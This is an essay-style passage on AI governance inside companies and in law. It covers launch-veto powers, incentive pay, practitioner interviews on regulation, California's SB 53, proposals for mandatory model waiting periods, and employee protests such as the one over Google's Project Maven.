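Another participant avoided delays altogether and said, "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." People who work this way stay welcome in meetings, which is important when they depend on a product team's goodwill, but they can't stop a team that insists on going ahead. Someone with authority to stop a launch doesn't have to persuade the team, and product managers who know this have a reason to consult her early.

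An employee with the authority to stop launches will stop too many if her employer blames her for every harm she lets through but never for delaying a useful product. She should therefore have to give written reasons, and the chief executive should be able to overrule her only in writing, with a copy to the board. SB 53 doesn't require any of this, although a developer's published plan must describe how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model. If a lab wrote the power to stop launches into its plan, ignoring that power would become illegal. The lab could later remove it, but would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

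Companies could also tie executives' goals to reducing harm. Deng and colleagues found that some already set employees targets for documentation, but documents are much easier to count than harms that didn't happen. An executive whose bonus depends on fewer reported incidents can earn it by making incidents harder to report.

A better bonus target for the executive in charge of ChatGPT would use a measure that she can't easily influence. OpenAI already estimates what share of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and an outside body could calculate that figure and help set the goal. Paying part of the bonus several years later would also give her a reason to care about harms that develop slowly, even if she expected to change jobs.

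### What practitioners say about regulation

Nearly all the participants Wang and colleagues interviewed said legal compliance was one reason their companies worked on responsible AI. One said that if a company is liable, "it's billions". Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief based on the interviews by Ali and colleagues, argues that regulation could give leaders a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect the people who work on it. The proposal is drawn from the difficulties of those interviewees, who worked in a largely unregulated field and had not seen regulation have these effects.

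The review by Deng and colleagues offers some evidence that regulation changes what people pay attention to. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and often said they had learned about it through EU privacy law. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank concerns. It also has the most established law behind it, although public debate about privacy may have influenced both the law and the rankings.

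Attention to fairness doesn't guarantee that companies test for it well. In a few studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people who knew how to do it. This gap between policy and practice, called decoupling, occurred under legal pressure, which suggests that regulators should check results as well as paperwork.

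Five participants in the study by Wang and colleagues described rules, or fears about rules, that had hampered their work. The clearest example is laws that restrict collecting or using data on sex or race. These laws protect people from misuse of the data, but a company that doesn't know which people in its data are women can't easily tell whether its model makes more mistakes about them. One participant's company collected people's pronouns instead of their gender. Another participant often couldn't tell what a regulation required or prohibited, and thought more rules for low-risk products would add work and achieve little.

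Expected laws can matter as much as existing ones. A participant at a large financial firm said it already followed much stricter standards than the law required, in case the law changed. Others hoped that good conduct would persuade regulators to leave companies alone, or at least give companies a voice in writing the rules. But one participant saw a reason to wait, since a company that acts early may find that the eventual law requires something different. Legislators can reduce that worry by announcing early what they intend to require, if they follow through.

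These participants spoke in the summer of 2023, before the EU had adopted its AI Act, so their experience was mostly with privacy and discrimination law. Their accounts are better evidence of how firms respond to regulation in general than of how frontier labs will respond to SB 53.

### Rules that bind every competitor

A careful company loses much less from a delay if its rivals must wait too. Labs could agree to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). An exemption would reduce the legal risk of an agreement, but any lab could still refuse to join or later withdraw.

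In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. The government could block training it considered too risky. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

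The waiting period addresses competition most directly. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. It can't safely wait much longer alone, because rivals might use the time to overtake it. If every American lab waited 90 days, none would lose ground to another. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, though, and their best models are only some months behind.

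David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Established firms can benefit from strict rules because they can afford compliance costs that newcomers can't. Suppose testing and paperwork cost each lab $50 million a year. That would be a tenth of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but less than a thousandth for Anthropic at its recent rate of sales.

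California's experience partly supports this objection. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters. According to the law's text, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so the law added relatively little work for Anthropic and required competitors that had done less to do similar work. But several technology trade groups opposed the bill or wanted changes, which would be surprising if it had been written to suit the industry.

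The objection fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory testing could protect large labs if it applied to small ones as well. The waiting period would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models and let others catch up, so self-interest would be an odd reason for a leading company to request it. Placing evaluators inside the labs carries a different risk, because people who depend on a company for access, and may hope to work there, can become reluctant to criticise it.

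A company's motives are also a poor guide to whether a rule is good. Looking at what a bill would remove is more useful. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If Congress weakened the federal powers during negotiations but kept the override, the labs could end up with fewer obligations than they have now.

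### Collective action by employees

Employees can pressure a lab to change a decision without waiting for new laws, because a lab that loses many skilled people can't quickly replace them. The best-known case is the protest against Google's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and within days it published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

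*Technology Ethics in Action* explains that Maven was part of the Department of Defense's $7.4 billion investment in AI in 2017 and gave Google a chance at billions of dollars in later work. Google gave up the contract and that chance because employees persuaded managers that losing staff and goodwill would be worse. The employees objected to a whole line of business, which individual developers can rarely do with any success.

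The victory lasted until February 2025, when Google revised its principles and removed the promise not to build weapons. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and a colleague explained the new principles by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI. The company had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it fired dozens of workers after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

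The protest also mostly shifted the work to another company. Palantir took over much of Project Maven, and Newsweek reported that Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in 2026. Employees at one company can keep their own work out of such a system, but they can't stop a competitor from building it. The AI workers who signed the July 2026 open letter avoided this problem by coming from many companies and asking the government to help slow the whole industry.
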